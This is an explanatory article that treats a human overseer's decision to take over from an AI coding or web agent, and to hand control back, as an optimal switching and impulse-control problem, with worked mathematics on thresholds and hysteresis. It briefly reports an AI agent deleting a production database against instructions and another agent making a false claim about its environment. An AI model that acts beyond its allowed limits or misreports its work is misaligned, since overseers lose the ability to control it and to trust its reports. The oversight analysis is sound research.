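# When an overseer should override an AI agent, viewed as an optimal switching problem

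## What does it mean to treat an override as a switching problem?

Optimal switching is a branch of stochastic control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that are partly random. It is used to find when a system should switch from one mode to another, given that each switch carries a penalty. Economists and engineers developed it for mines and power plants. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are systems, mostly built on large language models, that carry out long tasks by running code, calling other programs and operating websites. In one mode the agent works on its own, and in the other a human or a second program works in its place. The *overseer* is whoever watches the agent and can take control from it. An override is a *takeover*. A *hand-back* usually follows, and either one is a *handoff*.

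*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent worked on the Azure SDK for Java, a Microsoft software library. The agent tried and failed to read a script at the wrong path, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that the project had no authenticated set-up for npm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, but it had already inspected source code containing that set-up. A human watching these minor mistakes could take over at once, check the agent's next claims more carefully, or leave it alone. After a takeover, the human would also have to decide when to give control back.

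An overseer can override an agent too soon, because agents often correct their own errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents doing computer and web tasks, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. In one run, an agent looking up a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, but five steps later it had reopened the airline's page and resumed the query. A human who stepped in at every error would have done needless work about half the time. But waiting for the agent to correct itself is a poor plan in cases like one Yan and colleagues describe from July 2025, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes.

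### The parts of the problem

Solving this problem requires specifying what the overseer is trading off. The *state* is everything about the task that affects what happens next, including how far the code has got, whether the tests pass, and whether a false claim is still in the agent's working context. Two projects of equal quality can be in different states if one has just had a run of errors. The *mode* is whether the human or the AI is in control. In the human mode that Yan and colleagues describe, AI suggestions still enter the work, so errors remain possible.

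Each mode has a running cost. For the agent, this is mostly the expected harm from its mistakes, plus some computing. For the human, it is mostly time, though humans make mistakes too. Every intervention, however brief, also adds an *intervention cost*, because somebody has to read the log, work out what the agent was doing and perhaps throw away a half-finished change.

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, put these costs into one sum. Over a run of *L* steps, the total is

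$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big[\,w(a_t;\,s_t)+m(d_t)+h(d_{t-1}\to d_t)\Big]$$

where *s* is the state, *a* the action and *d* the party in control at step *t*. The first term is what the action costs in the world. The second is the cost of having that party in control, and the third is the cost of passing control from whoever had it a step earlier. A good switching rule makes the expected total as small as possible. The third term is there because, of two patterns with equal performance and equal amounts of human work, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prefer the one with fewer switches: every handoff puts an extra mental load on the person.

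The remaining part of the problem is what the overseer observes, and it is often the difficult one. The overseer rarely sees the state itself. It uses a log, some test results and the agent's own account, which was false in the npm case, to form a *belief*, the probability that the agent has gone wrong. Some models set this difficulty aside. For example, Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly and knows its type.

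An overseer still needs a separate way to stop an agent immediately, because Yan and colleagues leave incidents that need an instant override outside their model. They treat permissions and separated environments as the first line of defence. Switching theory applies to the decisions that remain once those safeguards are in place.

### Stopping, switching and impulses

"Override" covers several different acts, and control theorists have a separate class of problem for each.

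In *optimal stopping*, the overseer makes one irrevocable decision, which is when to permanently end the agent's run and withdraw its credentials.

In *optimal switching*, control passes back and forth between the human and the AI agent. For example, a human takes over to repair the build configuration, hands the task back, and may take over again an hour later. The rule for taking control and the rule for returning it depend on each other, because taking over is a smaller commitment when handing back is easy.

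In *impulse control*, the overseer suddenly changes the agent's situation but leaves the agent in control. For example, the overseer might roll the code back to the last version that passed its tests and let the agent carry on from there. The overseer chooses both when to act and how large the correction should be, such as whether to go back one commit or twenty.

People who use agents appear to do all three. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is an impulse. In 7% of cases, users wanted to take the next step themselves, which is a takeover. In another 7%, they had received enough help to go on alone, which is closest to stopping. These reasons match the three kinds of intervention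 only roughly, and Anthropic's model Claude did the sorting, but corrections appear much more common than takeovers.

The three classes are closely related mathematically. *Backward SDEs with constrained jumps and quasi-variational inequalities* (2008) treats impulse control as a sequence of stopping problems, with the state jumping between one and the next. Djehiche, Hamadène and Popier (2007), in *A Finite Horizon Optimal Multiple Switching Problem*, build the switching problem from stopping problems in a similar way. They start with no switches allowed, so the current mode runs to the end. With one switch allowed, choosing when to switch is a stopping problem, and the reward for stopping is the value of running the other mode from then on, less the switching cost. With two allowed, the value of the one-switch problem replaces the value of running the other mode. As the number of allowed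 switches grows, these values converge to the value of the problem with no limit on switches.

A crude switching rule is already in wide use in Claude Code's "auto mode". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an automatic classifier that checks each command and blocks the risky ones. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, count as a lack of progress, and the software then asks the human to approve actions. This is a *threshold policy*, a rule that intervenes when a measured quantity crosses a set level. Anthropic does not derive the three or the twenty from a calculation of costs, as switching theory would.

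### Why the steps cannot be judged one at a time

A simpler approach is to judge each action separately, without using modes. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) presents a monitor that does this for coding agents. Before a proposed action runs, the monitor allows it, redirects the agent or pauses it. The monitor is trained to predict whether the action threatens the eventual completion of the task, so it takes later effects into account. But its decision covers only that action and doesn't settle who should hold control for the next fifty.

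An overseer who weighs only the current step can make the wrong choice. Suppose an agent has gone off course and wastes three minutes of work at every step. Human control takes one minute of a person's time per step, and each handoff takes ten. Over a single step, a takeover uses eleven minutes to save three. The comparison is the same at each later step, so the overseer never steps in. If the agent stays off course for twenty steps, it wastes an hour, while a takeover, five steps of human repair and a hand-back would have taken twenty-five minutes. But if the agent would have corrected itself after three steps, waiting loses only nine minutes and is the better choice. The right decision depends on how long the trouble will last, which the overseer can't tell from the time lost in one step.

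A takeover also changes what happens afterwards. Yan and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that misreads a failing test and edits the wrong file; the output of that edit then misleads its next diagnosis. Catching the first error early prevents the others. The effect can run the other way too. Duan and colleagues report that an agent's recovery from one error can help it recover from later errors of the same type, so a human who steps in may cut short something useful. (That evidence is observational, and an agent that recovers twice may simply be on a task that suits it.)

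Frequent intervention also wears down the human's attention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which it had swapped one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published this in support of its automatic alternative, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the low overall rate may not carry over to people guarding their own projects. The decline matters more here, because each request for approval seems to make the next one less effective, and a rule that evaluates each check separately misses this effect.

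Because every intervention has a fixed overhead, an overseer can also intervene too often. Suppose an agent's small flaws accumulate steadily, so that *t* hours after the last clean-up they waste 5*t* minutes of work per hour, and the overseer needs ten minutes to get their bearings at each clean-up. Cleaning up every *T* hours then loses an average of 10/*T* + 2.5*T* minutes per hour. This loss is lowest at two-hour intervals, when it is 10 minutes per hour. Cleaning up every half hour loses 21.25 minutes per hour, as much as cleaning up every eight hours.

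Mathematicians build a minimum cost for each switch into their assumptions. *Remarks on Viscosity Super-Solutions of Quasi-Variational Inequalities* (2020) assigns a strictly positive fixed cost to every impulse, no matter how small. Djehiche and colleagues likewise require every switching cost to stay above some positive minimum, and show that a strategy with any chance of switching infinitely often then has an expected profit of minus infinity. Without this minimum, a rule could switch modes with every small change in the evidence and incur almost no cost.

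Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have moved on their own from judging each step to stepping in while the agent is running. In Anthropic's usage data, newcomers let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

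### From warehouses to coding agents

The first serious work on this trade-off was about inventory. A firm that pays a fixed charge for every order should not order one item at a time, but if it waits too long, it runs out. Arrow, Harris and Marschak published their paper on the question in 1951, and *The Genesis of "Optimal Inventory Policy"* later recounted the paper's history. Researchers in the 1950s suspected that the best rule had a simple form, now called an (*s*, *S*) policy, in which the firm orders nothing until stock falls below a low level *s*, then orders enough to bring it up to *S*.

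Proving it was harder because the *value function* (the best achievable expected future cost from each stock level) was neither convex nor concave, so the standard arguments failed, as Gallego and Sethi (2004) explain in *K-Convexity in ℜn*. Herbert Scarf solved this problem in a 1960 paper by using *K*-convexity, a weaker property than convexity. A cost curve is *K*-convex if a straight line through any two of its points, extended to the right, never rises above the curve by more than the fixed cost *K*. The curve can therefore have bumps, but none big enough to invalidate the simple rule.

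Alain Bensoussan and Jacques-Louis Lions developed a general theory of such problems in a series of notes that began in 1973. *Contrôle impulsionnel et équations quasi variationnelles* (Lions, 1974), which summarizes a lecture course, again starts from a warehouse, with a fixed cost per order and further costs for storage and for running out. Only plans with finitely many orders are worth considering, which Lions gives as the reason for the name "impulse control". The summary also sets out the *quasi-variational inequality*, the condition that separates the states in which to wait from those in which to act. Lions considered random demand the most important extension, and it is the case that matters for an overseer, who cannot know when an agent will next go wrong.

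The study of switching between modes came out of economics. Djehiche and colleagues credit Brennan and Schwartz (1985) with probably the first two-mode model, for an investment in natural resources. In *Optimal Switching in an Economic-Activity Under Uncertainty*, Brekke and Øksendal (1994) treated the general problem of when to open and close a set of production activities, given the costs of opening, running and closing them. They also worked out the explicit rule for extracting a resource whose price fluctuates at random. Djehiche and colleagues use the example of a gas-fired power plant, which can be off, run various sets of turbines, or run at full capacity.

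These models differ from the AI case in that electricity prices move the same way whichever turbines are running, while whoever controls a codebase keeps changing it. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues allowed for this in their early application to human and machine control, where the party in control picks the action and the action affects the next state. They tested their method in a simulation of semi-autonomous driving. Two years later, in *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) presented what they believed to be the first framework for learning impulse control by trial and error.

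Direct applications to the oversight of autonomous agents are mostly from 2026. Besides the delegation model of Yan and colleagues, *Flip-Team* (2026) presents a game in which a human and an autonomous agent each choose between staying idle and acting to shift control. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) compares the expected future cost under each controller with the costs of switching. This literature is small, and part of it concerns robots rather than language models. Most of the relevant theorems are general, and their usual examples are warehouses, mines and power plants. The manager of a power plant knows roughly what a restart costs and can look up the price of gas, whereas the overseer of an AI agent often has to estimate both the cost of stepping in and the agent's state.

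## How does the theory decide when to intervene?

The simplest case has a single kind of intervention and nothing random. An overseer can roll a coding agent's work back to a clean version. After a rollback the agent's flaws build up again, so that *t* hours later they do harm at a rate of *at* per hour, and each rollback costs *K*. Over a cycle of *T* hours the harm adds up to *aT*²/2, and the overseer pays *K* once. The average cost per hour is

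$$\frac{K}{T}+\frac{aT}{2}.$$

Longer cycles shrink the first term and enlarge the second. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, at $T^*=\sqrt{2K/a}$. With *a* = 0.5 and *K* = 9, the overseer should roll back every six hours, at a total cost of 3 per hour, half of it harm and half rollback cost. The two-hour clean-ups described earlier come from the same formula, with *a* = 5 and *K* = 10. A moderate error in the interval raises the total cost only slightly, to 3.25 per hour if the overseer in the first example rolls back every four hours or every nine.

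The same rule can be stated in terms of the harm rate, and this form carries over to harder problems. Six hours after a rollback, the harm rate is 0.5 × 6 = 3 per hour, which equals the average loss per hour over the whole plan. Delaying a rollback by a minute adds a minute of harm at the current rate, but it also delays every later cycle by a minute, which saves a minute of loss at the average rate. So the overseer should wait while the harm rate is below 3 per hour and roll back when it reaches 3. In this form, the rule depends on the state of the work and doesn't require tracking the time since the last rollback.

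The calculation compares only plans with equal intervals and assumes that flaws build up on a fixed schedule, although a real agent may work without flaws all day or go wrong in the first minute. It also leaves out the human mode.

### The value of each mode

The general theory starts from two *value functions*, one for each mode. $V_A(x)$ is the expected cost from now on if the state is *x*, the agent is now in control, and the overseer makes every later decision as well as possible. $V_H(x)$ is the same with the human now in control. When a task has no fixed end, mathematicians usually discount future costs at some rate ρ, so that a cost *t* hours away counts for $e^{-\rho t}$ of its size and the total stays finite.

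The next ingredient is the *intervention operator*, written $\mathcal{M}$. It turns a value function into the best result of intervening right now, with the cost of the intervention included. For switching it is simple:

$$\mathcal{M}V_A(x)=V_H(x)+c_{AH},\qquad \mathcal{M}V_H(x)=V_A(x)+c_{HA},$$

where $c_{AH}$ is the cost of a takeover and $c_{HA}$ the cost of a hand-back. For impulses the overseer must also choose the size of the correction. The chapter *Impulse Control of Jump Diffusions* in Øksendal and Sulem's textbook *Applied Stochastic Control of Jump Diffusions* (2019) gives the general form, which for costs is

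$$\mathcal{M}V(x)=\min_{\zeta}\,\big[V(\Gamma(x,\zeta))+c(x,\zeta)\big].$$

Here ζ is the correction, $\Gamma(x,\zeta)$ is the state just after it, and $c(x,\zeta)$ is its cost. If ζ is the number of commits to undo, the value of ζ that attains the minimum is how far back to go. Cao, Dong and Yang (2025), in *A Two-fold Randomization Framework for Impulse Control Problems*, also require two separate corrections to cost at least a fixed amount more than one correction of the combined size. An overseer then has no reason to split a rollback into several smaller ones at the same moment.

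The operator covers only the corrections that exist. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat rollbacks, throttling, sandboxing and halts of AI agents as impulses. They point out that none of these corrections can undo a wire transfer or a rewritten repository history, so the overseer has to make such actions impossible for the agent beforehand.

### Waiting against intervening

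Suppose the overseer looks at the work every Δ hours. At each look there are two choices, to wait until the next look or to intervene now, and the value function is the cheaper of the two:

$$V_i(x)=\min\Big\{\,f_i(x)\,\Delta+e^{-\rho\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[V_i(X_\Delta)\big],\;\; \mathcal{M}V_i(x)\Big\}.$$

Here *i* is the current mode, $f_i(x)$ is its running cost per hour, $X_\Delta$ is the state at the next look, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over what may happen before then if control stays where it is. This is a Bellman equation, which breaks a long problem into one decision now and the value of everything after it. Ludkovski (2022), in *Regression Monte Carlo for Impulse Control*, writes the same equation for profits and splits the decision at each look into whether to act and, if so, which action to take.

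The earlier example of an agent that has gone off course shows the equation at work. The agent wastes three minutes per step, and a takeover, a repair and a hand-back take twenty-five minutes in all. Suppose now that the agent has the same chance *p* of correcting itself at every step, and ignore discounting. The equation becomes

$$V=\min\{\,3+(1-p)V,\;25\,\}.$$

An overseer who always waits loses 3/*p* minutes on average. If *p* is 0.2, that is 15 minutes, so waiting is better. If *p* is 0.05, it is an hour, so the overseer should take over at once. The two choices are equally good at *p* = 0.12. The *V* on the right-hand side includes the losses from all later steps, which an overseer who weighs one step at a time leaves out.

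In continuous time the overseer can act at any instant, and the equation changes form. Let the state be a single number, say the amount of undetected error in a codebase, that moves according to

$$dX_t=b_i(X_t)\,dt+\sigma_i(X_t)\,dW_t.$$

The drift $b_i$ is the state's average speed in mode *i*, perhaps upwards under the agent and downwards under the human. The volatility $\sigma_i$ sets the size of its random fluctuations, and *W* is Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of continuous noise. Over a short time Δ, the expected change in a smooth function φ of the state is about $\mathcal{L}_i\varphi(x)\,\Delta$, where

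$$\mathcal{L}_i\varphi=b_i\,\varphi'+\tfrac12\sigma_i^2\,\varphi''.$$

The term with the slope φ′ comes from the average movement, and the term with the curvature φ″ comes from the noise, because where a curve bends upwards, a random step up adds more than an equal step down takes away.

An overseer who waits for a time Δ therefore pays $f_i\Delta$, while the discounted future cost changes by about $(\mathcal{L}_iV_i-\rho V_i)\Delta$. Because $V_i$ is already the lowest achievable cost, waiting cannot improve on it, so $f_i+\mathcal{L}_iV_i-\rho V_i$ is never negative. Intervening cannot improve on it either, so $\mathcal{M}V_i-V_i$ is never negative. And since one of the two choices must be the best one, at least one of these quantities is zero at every state:

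$$\min\big\{\,f_i+\mathcal{L}_iV_i-\rho V_i,\;\; \mathcal{M}V_i-V_i\,\big\}=0.$$

This is the *quasi-variational inequality*. Cao and colleagues use it in this form for impulse control. In *On the smooth-fit property for one-dimensional optimal switching problem*, Pham writes one such condition for each mode, with the signs reversed because the problem is stated in terms of profit. In an ordinary stopping problem, the reward for stopping is a known function, and the condition is a plain variational inequality. Here it is called "quasi" because $\mathcal{M}V_i$ contains the unknown value functions. The value of taking over depends on the value of human control, which depends on the value of handing back.

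The condition divides the states in each mode into two sets. In the *continuation region*, $V_i<\mathcal{M}V_i$, and carrying on is better than intervening. In the *intervention region*, $V_i=\mathcal{M}V_i$, and the overseer should intervene at once. A solution of the quasi-variational inequality therefore determines the overseer's right choice at every state in both modes.

Besides drifting, an agent can cause a sudden change, such as deleting a directory with a single command. Øksendal and Sulem allow for this by adding a term to $\mathcal{L}$ that averages over the possible jumps and their rates. The rest of the argument has the same structure.

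### Proving that a rule is optimal

The derivation above assumed that the value function is smooth enough to differentiate. In practice, mathematicians often start by guessing the form of the rule instead. They then calculate its cost function and check that function against a list of conditions. If it meets them, a *verification theorem* guarantees that it is the true value function and that the rule is optimal.

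The rollback example shows why this works. Let *x* be the current harm rate, which rises by 0.5 per hour, and let *W*(*x*) be the extra future cost of starting at *x* rather than from a clean version. The candidate is

$$W(x)=6x-x^2\ \text{ for } x\le 3,\qquad W(x)=9\ \text{ for } x>3.$$

The original problem had no discounting, so the long-run average cost of 3 takes its place, and the quasi-variational inequality reads

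$$\min\{\,x-3+0.5\,W'(x),\;\; 9-W(x)\,\}=0.$$

Below *x* = 3, the slope is 6 − 2*x* and the waiting term is zero. Above *x* = 3, *W* equals 9 and the intervention term is zero.

*W* also gives a lower bound on the total loss, meaning harm plus 9 per rollback, under any plan, however irregular. Between rollbacks, the harm rate plus the rate of change of *W* is at least 3 per hour. Each rollback lowers *W* by at most 9 and adds 9 to the loss, so the sum of the two never falls at a rollback. Over *S* hours from a clean start, the total loss plus the final value of *W* is therefore at least 3*S*. Since *W* never exceeds 9, the total loss is at least 3*S* − 9. Over 1,000 hours, this makes the loss at least 2,991 under any plan, compared with 2,992 under the six-hour plan.

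The general theorem replaces these sums with expectations. Suppose that the drift and volatility in each mode vary at a bounded rate with the state (mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition), that there is some noise at every state, and that both switching costs are positive constants. A strategy is admissible if it makes only finitely many switches in any finite time. In a version for two modes and for costs, built on Øksendal and Sulem's conditions, the theorem concerns a pair of candidate functions $\varphi_A$ and $\varphi_H$ with these properties:

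- Smoothness: each function has a continuous slope everywhere. It also has a continuous second derivative, except perhaps at finitely many points, near which the second derivative stays bounded.
- Inequalities: in each mode *i*, with *j* the other mode, $\varphi_i\le\varphi_j+c_{ij}$ at every state, and $f_i+\mathcal{L}_i\varphi_i-\rho\varphi_i\ge 0$ wherever the second derivative exists.
- Equality while waiting: $f_i+\mathcal{L}_i\varphi_i-\rho\varphi_i=0$ wherever $\varphi_i<\varphi_j+c_{ij}$.
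- Growth: the running costs and the candidates grow no faster than some fixed power of |*x*|, and discounting outweighs that growth. Under every admissible strategy the expected discounted running cost is finite, and the expected size of the candidate at time *T*, multiplied by $e^{-\rho T}$, shrinks to zero as *T* increases.
- Admissibility: the rule "leave mode *i* as soon as $\varphi_i=\varphi_j+c_{ij}$" makes only finitely many switches in any finite time.

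Then $\varphi_A=V_A$ and $\varphi_H=V_H$, and the rule is optimal.

The proof has two halves. The first half shows that no strategy beats the candidate. Take any admissible strategy that starts in mode *i* at state *x*, and follow the discounted candidate along the path. Between switches, Itô's formula, the chain rule for random processes, gives the expected change as the average of $\mathcal{L}\varphi-\rho\varphi$, which by the inequalities is at least −*f*. At a switch from *i* to *j*, the candidate changes by $\varphi_j-\varphi_i$, which is at least $-c_{ij}$. Adding the pieces up to time *T* gives

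$$\varphi_i(x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{discounted running and switching costs up to } T\big]+e^{-\rho T}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi_{I_T}(X_T)\big],$$

where $I_T$ is the mode at time *T*. As *T* grows, the growth condition removes the last term. The candidate is therefore no higher than the cost of any strategy.

The second half of the argument applies the same calculation to the candidate's own rule. That rule waits only where the waiting inequality is an equality, and switches only where $\varphi_i=\varphi_j+c_{ij}$. Each inequality in the calculation therefore becomes an equality, and the rule's cost equals $\varphi_i(x)$. No strategy can have a lower cost, so the rule is optimal.

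Without the growth condition, the theorem would be false. The equation has many solutions in the continuation region, because adding certain exponential terms to one solution gives another. In an example with running cost *x*², Øksendal and Sulem discard one exponential because it would make the candidate solution grow exponentially as *x* falls, whereas the cost of never intervening grows only like *x*².

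Here, admissibility follows from the switching costs. The human takes over where $\varphi_A-\varphi_H$ equals $c_{AH}$ and hands control back where it equals $-c_{HA}$, so the difference must move by $c_{AH}+c_{HA}$ between switches. A continuously moving state can do this only finitely many times in a finite period. The same gap explains why control passes to the human at one level of risk and back at another. The argument requires only that the sum of the two costs be positive. Hamadène and Zhang (2007), in *The Starting and Stopping Problem under Knightian Uncertainty*, assume just that, so in their model of a power plant a switch may be free in one direction if the return is not.

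### Finding the threshold by smooth fit

A verification theorem can only check a candidate solution, so mathematicians must first construct one. They usually guess that the continuation region ends at some threshold *x*\*, solve the waiting equation on one side of it, and use the intervention cost on the other. The two pieces must meet at *x*\*, and they must also have the same slope there, a condition called *smooth fit*.

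For rollbacks, let *g* be the unknown average cost. The waiting equation gives $W(x)=2gx-x^2$ below the threshold *x*\*, and *W* is flat at 9 above it. The slopes match at the threshold when $2g-2x^*=0$, so *x*\* = *g*. The heights match when *g*² = 9, so the threshold and the average cost are both 3. This gives both values without minimising over *T*. The second derivative still jumps from −2 to 0 at the threshold, which is why the smoothness condition allows exceptions at a few points.

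The slopes match in general because a corner in $V_A$ at the threshold would lead to a contradiction. In mode *A*, the function $V_A$ can never rise above $V_H+c_{AH}$, and it touches that curve at the threshold, so a corner there would have to point upwards, like the ridge of a roof. Noise would then push the state to one side or the other, where $V_A$ is lower on average. Over a short time Δ, this would reduce the expected cost by an amount proportional to the square root of Δ, whereas the running cost of waiting is proportional only to Δ. For a small enough Δ, waiting briefly would therefore cost less than $V_A$, which is supposed to be the minimum. Pham used this kind of contradiction to prove that the slopes match in switching problems with any finite number of modes. The theorem requires a one-dimensional state, noise at every state, Lipschitz drifts, volatilities and profits, and positive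 switching costs under which switching through a third mode never costs less than switching directly.

Smooth fit also shows how much an overseer gains by waiting. *Explicit solution to an optimal switching problem in the two regimes case* (Ly Vath and Pham, 2005) solves a problem in which a firm's profit is a power of a randomly moving price, and the price has better prospects in one regime than in the other. The firm should move to the better regime once the price passes a threshold, and never move back. This threshold is higher than the price at which the expected gain from moving just covers the switching cost. With a discount rate of 4% a year, no drift in the current regime, a volatility of 20% and profit equal to the square root of the price, the paper's formula puts the threshold where the gain is 4/3 of the cost. At a volatility of 40%, the ratio rises to 1.58. A firm that switches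 at break-even gives up the chance to see whether the price falls back and makes the switch pointless. Similarly, an overseer who intervenes too early gives up the chance to see whether the agent might recover.

Øksendal and Sulem's example with the running cost *x*² is a random version of the rollback problem. Their own reading of it concerns a central bank that defends an exchange rate, but *x* could equally be the error in a codebase. A correction of size ζ costs *c* + λζ, a fixed part and a part proportional to the amount removed. The best rule is to wait until *x* reaches a level *x*\* and then bring it down to a lower level $\hat{x}$. Three equations fix the solution:

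$$\psi'(x^*)=\lambda,\qquad \psi'(\hat{x})=\lambda,\qquad \psi(x^*)=\psi(\hat{x})+c+\lambda(x^*-\hat{x}),$$

where ψ is the value function with the discounting to the starting date taken out. The condition at *x*\* is smooth fit. The condition at $\hat{x}$ determines the size of the correction: the last unit of error removed saves exactly what it costs to remove. The target $\hat{x}$ is above zero, so the overseer should stop short of a complete reset.

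The fixed part *c* makes the overseer wait and then intervene in large steps. *General existence and uniqueness of viscosity solutions for impulse control of jump-diffusions* (2011) places problems with only proportional costs in a different class, singular control, in which a controller can make many tiny adjustments. Even a very small fixed cost has a large effect, and Øksendal and Sulem report that the value function becomes infinitely sensitive to *c* as *c* approaches zero. The rollback formula behaves in the same way. With *a* = 0.5, the lowest average cost is the square root of *K*, so a tool that cut the cost of a rollback a hundredfold, from 9 to 0.09, would cut the hourly cost only tenfold, from 3 to 0.3.

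Ludkovski notes that impulse problems rarely have explicit solutions, partly because one must solve for so many unknowns at once, including the thresholds, the targets and the value function. Most solved cases have a single state variable, simple dynamics and costs that don't change with time.

### When the value function is not smooth

If some part of the state moves without noise, the argument that rules out corners fails, and the value function *V* may have them. *V* has no derivative at a corner, so the quasi-variational inequality has no ordinary meaning there. The usual remedy is the *viscosity solution*, which replaces the missing derivatives with those of a smooth test function that touches *V* at that point and otherwise stays on one side of it. The left-hand side of the inequality must be at least zero for every test function that touches from above, and at most zero for every one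 that touches from below. A continuous function that meets both conditions at every point is a viscosity solution. Where *V* is smooth, this definition agrees with the ordinary meaning.

The definition is useful because viscosity solutions can be proved unique. Ly Vath and Pham prove that, in their problem, the value functions are the only viscosity solutions that grow at most linearly and vanish as the price goes to zero. Finding solutions with these properties is therefore enough to identify the value functions, and they present this as an alternative to the classical verification argument. For impulse control, *A general verification result for stochastic impulse control problems* constructs optimal strategies from a value function that need only be continuous, provided that the quasi-variational inequality satisfies the kind of comparison condition that gives uniqueness.

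Another approach avoids differential equations. A coding agent's next move may depend on its whole history, in which case no short list of numbers can serve as the state. Hamadène and Jeanblanc (2007), in *On the Starting and Stopping Problem*, studied a project that its owner can start and stop repeatedly, and they allowed the underlying process to be a general one that may depend on its past. One of their main tools was the Snell envelope. For an offer that changes in value over time and can be accepted only once, the Snell envelope is the value, at each moment, of still having the right to accept. It is never below the value of the offer, and under mild conditions the best time to accept is when the two are first equal.

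Djehiche and colleagues extended the method to any finite number of modes and proved a verification theorem. Their candidates are continuous random processes, one per mode. Each must equal the value of the best single stopping time, where the reward for stopping is the best of the other candidates minus the switching cost. Processes that satisfy these linked conditions are unique and equal the true values, and the optimal strategy switches whenever the current mode's candidate equals its reward for stopping. The proof has the same two halves as before but needs no derivatives. It assumes that all uncertainty comes from Brownian motion, which rules out sudden jumps in the information that reaches the overseer.

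These theorems also assume that whoever applies them knows the probabilities. Hamadène and Zhang relaxed this assumption for the power plant. In one of their examples, the manager knows only that the growth rate of the electricity price lies between −κ and κ, and looks for the strategy with the best worst-case result. They prove a verification theorem for that problem too. The manager still has to know κ and the switching costs, and an overseer trained from data may know neither.

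## Why does control pass to the human at one risk level and back at another?

When every handoff carries a penalty, the best rule for an overseer usually has two risk thresholds. The human takes over when the risk rises to the upper threshold and hands control back only when the risk falls to the lower one. An example simple enough to solve by hand shows why the thresholds differ and how far apart they should be.

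### A worked illustration

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let *X* be the expected harm, in dollars per hour, that the agent does while in control. *X* moves as Brownian motion with no drift and a variance of σ² = 16 per hour, so it typically changes by about 4 in an hour. It stays between 0 and 20, turning back whenever it reaches either limit. Human control costs *c* = 10 dollars per hour whatever *X* is, and each handoff, in either direction, costs *K* = 9 dollars. The overseer can see *X* at all times, and *X* moves in the same way whoever is in control. *X* could represent the difficulty of the material the task has reached, which neither the agent nor the human can change.

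If handoffs were free, the human would work whenever *X* was above 10 and the agent whenever it was below. Let *y* = *X* − 10 be the extra cost per hour of leaving the agent in control. Let $w=V_A-V_H$ be the difference between the two value functions, which is how much worse it is to have the agent in control than the human, including all later costs. By the general rule, the human takes over where *w* = *K* and hands back control where *w* = −*K*. Between those values, the overseer leaves control unchanged.

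While the overseer waits, the waiting equation holds in both modes. With the long-run average cost *g* in place of discounting, as in the rollback example, the two equations are

$$x-g+\tfrac12\sigma^2V_A''=0,\qquad c-g+\tfrac12\sigma^2V_H''=0.$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes *g* and leaves $\tfrac12\sigma^2w''=-y$. The set-up is symmetric around *y* = 0, so the thresholds lie at *b* and −*b* for some unknown *b*, and *w* is zero in the middle. Beyond the upper threshold *w* is flat at *K*. Smooth fit, which Pham proved for switching problems with one state variable, therefore requires $w'(b)=0$. Integrating twice with these conditions gives

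$$w(y)=\frac{b^2y-y^3/3}{\sigma^2}.$$

The last condition is that *w*(*b*) = *K*. Substituting *b* gives $2b^3/(3\sigma^2)=K$, or

$$b^3=\tfrac32\,\sigma^2K.$$

With σ² = 16 and *K* = 9, *b*³ is 216, so *b* is 6. The human should take over when the expected harm reaches 16 dollars per hour and hand control back when it falls to 4.

This is only a candidate until it passes the verification conditions. Between the thresholds, the slope of *w* is (36 − *y*²)/16, which is positive, so *w* rises from −9 to 9 and an early handoff never beats waiting. Above 16, $V_A$ equals $V_H+9$, so the two functions have the same second derivative. The left-hand side of the agent's waiting equation therefore equals the left-hand side of the human's, which is zero, plus *y*. Since *y* is at least 6 there, waiting is worse than taking over. Below 4, the same calculation for the human's equation gives −*y*, which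 is also at least 6, so waiting is worse than handing back control. The growth condition holds because *X* is bounded, and the distance between the thresholds rules out infinitely many handoffs in a finite time. The rule is therefore optimal. Its average cost, including handoffs, is $8.40 per hour, compared with $10 for leaving either party in control permanently.

At any harm rate between 4 and 16, either the human or the agent may be in control, depending on which threshold *X* touched last. This dependence on the past is called *hysteresis*. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21 has it too.

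The example also shows that only the cost of a round trip matters. Takeovers and hand-backs alternate, so a takeover costing $14 and a hand-back costing $4 lead to the same two thresholds as $9 for each. (With discounting this is no longer exactly true, because the takeover comes first.)

### Why the human does not take over sooner

At a harm rate of 15, the agent costs 5 dollars per hour more than the human would, yet the overseer leaves it in control. An overseer who treated each switch as final would take over earlier, at about 11.45. If the human took over at 10 + *y* and stayed for good, the total expected saving would be (100*y* − *y*³/3)/16 dollars. The saving is finite because *X* eventually returns to its average of 10, where both parties cost the same. It covers the $9 cost once *y* reaches about 1.45. By the same argument, this overseer would hand control back at about 8.55.

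That overseer gains nothing by switching. Each handoff saves just enough to cover its own cost, so the average cost is exactly $10 per hour, the same as never switching. De Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs*, found the same mistake in a trading problem. Their trader always holds the largest position allowed, betting either on a rise or on a fall, and pays to reverse it. The naive rule is to reverse as soon as the expected future gain exceeds the cost. They point out that comparing the gain with the cost is sound, but that this rule miscalculates the gain because it leaves out the trader's later decisions.

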